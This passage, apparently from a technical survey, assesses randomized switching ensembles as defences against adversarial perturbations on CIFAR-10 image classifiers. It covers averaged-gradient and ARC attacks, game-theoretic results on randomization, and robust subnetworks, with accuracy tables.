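A perturbation along the mean gradient lowers all five scores equally. At a length of 1.80 it fools every copy, so switching always fails at the same length where averaging fails. At shorter lengths, switching fails part of the time while the average score still gives the correct label. Switching beats a majority vote only at lengths from 1.54 to 1.80, where most of the copies are wrong but at least one is still right.

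In this model, switching and averaging defend equally well against an attacker who has none of the weights, because a transferred perturbation affects every copy in the same way. The main advantage of switching is therefore that it runs only one network per input.

### Attacks that average gradients

The table also shows that testing a switching defence by following the mean gradient can overestimate its accuracy under attack. At a length of 1.69, a well-chosen perturbation fools four of the five copies, but one along the mean gradient fools none. The test would give an accuracy of 100%, when the true worst case is 20%.

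Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that this can happen for linear classifiers with two classes. The gradient of the expected loss is

$$g = -y \sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight vector of member $i$ and $\lambda_i$ lies between 0 and 1. Following this gradient amounts to attacking a single classifier with blended weights, which need not be one of the members. With cross-entropy loss, $\lambda_i$ is largest for members that the attack has already fooled, the same fault that Feng and colleagues found in attacks on averaged networks. If the members' weighted gradients point in opposite directions, they can cancel, and the attack stops moving.

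Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed an attack, called ARC, that goes through the members one at a time. For each member, it adds just enough of that member's adversarial direction to fool it, rescales the perturbation to the budget, and keeps the change only if the expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that, for linear classifiers that all classify the original image correctly, ARC always finds a harmful perturbation if one exists within the budget. For neural networks, ARC treats each member as linear near the current image and repeats the procedure, but it does not have the same guarantee.

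### Random choice in game theory

Game theory provides a more general argument for random defences. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats classification as a game in which a defender chooses a classifier and an attacker chooses how to perturb each input. The attacker receives a small penalty for every input changed, or for the size of the change. The paper proves that if neither side acts at random, the game has no equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither player would want to change). Once the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack always works better.

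It follows that a perturbation must be strictly less effective when the attacker doesn't know the classifier than when the attacker does. This is consistent with transferred attacks being weaker than white-box attacks. But the theorem assumes the defender can choose any continuous classifier, so it can't be used to estimate how much less effective an attack would be when the defender chooses among retrained copies.

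Pinot and colleagues then prove that a random mixture of two classifiers can beat any single one. Start with a classifier $h_1$, find the best attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the best classifier against that attack. If the attacker pays $\lambda$ for each changed input, where a certain error is worth 1, the mixture beats $h_1$ whenever it uses $h_1$ with a probability $\alpha$ such that

$$\max(\lambda,\, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1 .$$

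This condition greatly limits the result. It implies that $1-\alpha$, the chance that $h_2$ answers, is smaller than $\lambda$, the attacker's penalty for changing an image, so fooling only $h_2$ is not worth the penalty. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the range of allowed values for $\alpha$ shrinks to nothing. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any gain in standard tests, where the attacker can change every image without penalty.

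*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which both the defender and the attacker may act at random. It proves that the game always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its strategy, and gives algorithms for learning a mixture of classifiers that is close to optimal. This result doesn't imply that a pool of retrained copies is such a mixture, since the best mixture may need classifiers trained specifically to complement each other.

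### Testing the trained mixtures again

Pinot and colleagues based a training method on their theorem. They trained $h_1$ adversarially and then trained $h_2$ in the ordinary way on images perturbed to fool $h_1$. The two networks are not retrained copies, because the second learns from the first one's weaknesses. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 55% accurate under an averaged-gradient attack with a budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for $h_1$ alone. On unperturbed images, the mixture was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for $h_1$.

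Dbouk and Shanbhag repeated the test with their own networks and found that the gain disappeared under ARC. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget.

| Architecture | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, averaged-gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
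| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Every mixture was less robust than its first network alone. The mixtures used that network about 90% of the time, and the accuracy in the last column is close to 90% of the accuracy in the first. The second network therefore seems to have added almost nothing to accuracy under attack. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, accuracy under ARC was always highest when the first network answered every time, as the condition on $\alpha$ would suggest for an attacker who faces no penalty.

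With ten random restarts instead of one, the averaged-gradient attack reached a higher expected loss, but accuracy on the ResNet-20 mixture rose slightly, from 62.8% to 63.0%. The average loss can increase when a member that already misclassifies an input becomes more confident in its wrong answer, which causes no further errors.

Low transfer between members did not protect a switching defence either. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested random switching between three ResNet-20 networks from DVERGE, a method that trains ensemble members to rely on different brittle features. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on perturbations made for the others, but none on perturbations made for itself. If an attack could only target one network at a time, random switching would keep about 58% accuracy. With a budget of 8/255, the averaged-gradient attack reduced it to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. A single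 perturbation could evidently fool two or three of the networks at once, even though perturbations made for one rarely fooled another.

Even the ARC figures may be too high. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) introduces an attack, ARC-R, that exposed more weaknesses than ARC in random ensembles on CIFAR-10, across several architectures and training methods.

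### Switching between subnetworks

Another way to get different weaknesses is to take several subnetworks from a single random initialisation. In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) leave the weights untrained. They use perturbed images, as in adversarial training, to learn which weights to keep, and set the rest to zero. The resulting subnetworks can be nearly as robust as an adversarially trained network of the same design. One that kept 20% of the weights of a ResNet18 was about two percentage points less accurate under attack than the adversarially trained ResNet18.

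Adversarial perturbations transferred poorly between subnetworks that kept different shares of the weights, although all the weights came from the same initialisation. Networks can therefore have different weaknesses without having different initial weights. Fu and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that switches at random between six subnetworks, each of which keeps between 5% and 30% of the weights. The defence needs little extra storage because the subnetworks share one set of weights.

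On CIFAR-10, the defence kept 63.9% accuracy when the attacker used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255 to compute each perturbation on a randomly chosen subnetwork. An adversarially trained ResNet18 kept 50.2%. The defence was less accurate than the ResNet18 on unperturbed images, at 77.5% compared with 81.7%.

Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks designed for switching. Averaging the gradients of all six subnetworks left 57.6% accuracy, and attacking their average output left 59.1%. Auto-Attack, a standard collection of attacks, was considerably stronger than either and left 51.9%. It reduced the adversarially trained network to 46.4%, which cuts the defence's advantage from 13.7 percentage points to 5.5. An attack that targets the subnetworks one at a time, as ARC does, might reduce it further. Much of the remaining accuracy probably comes from the subnetworks' own robustness, since an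 attacker has to overcome that whichever subnetwork answers.
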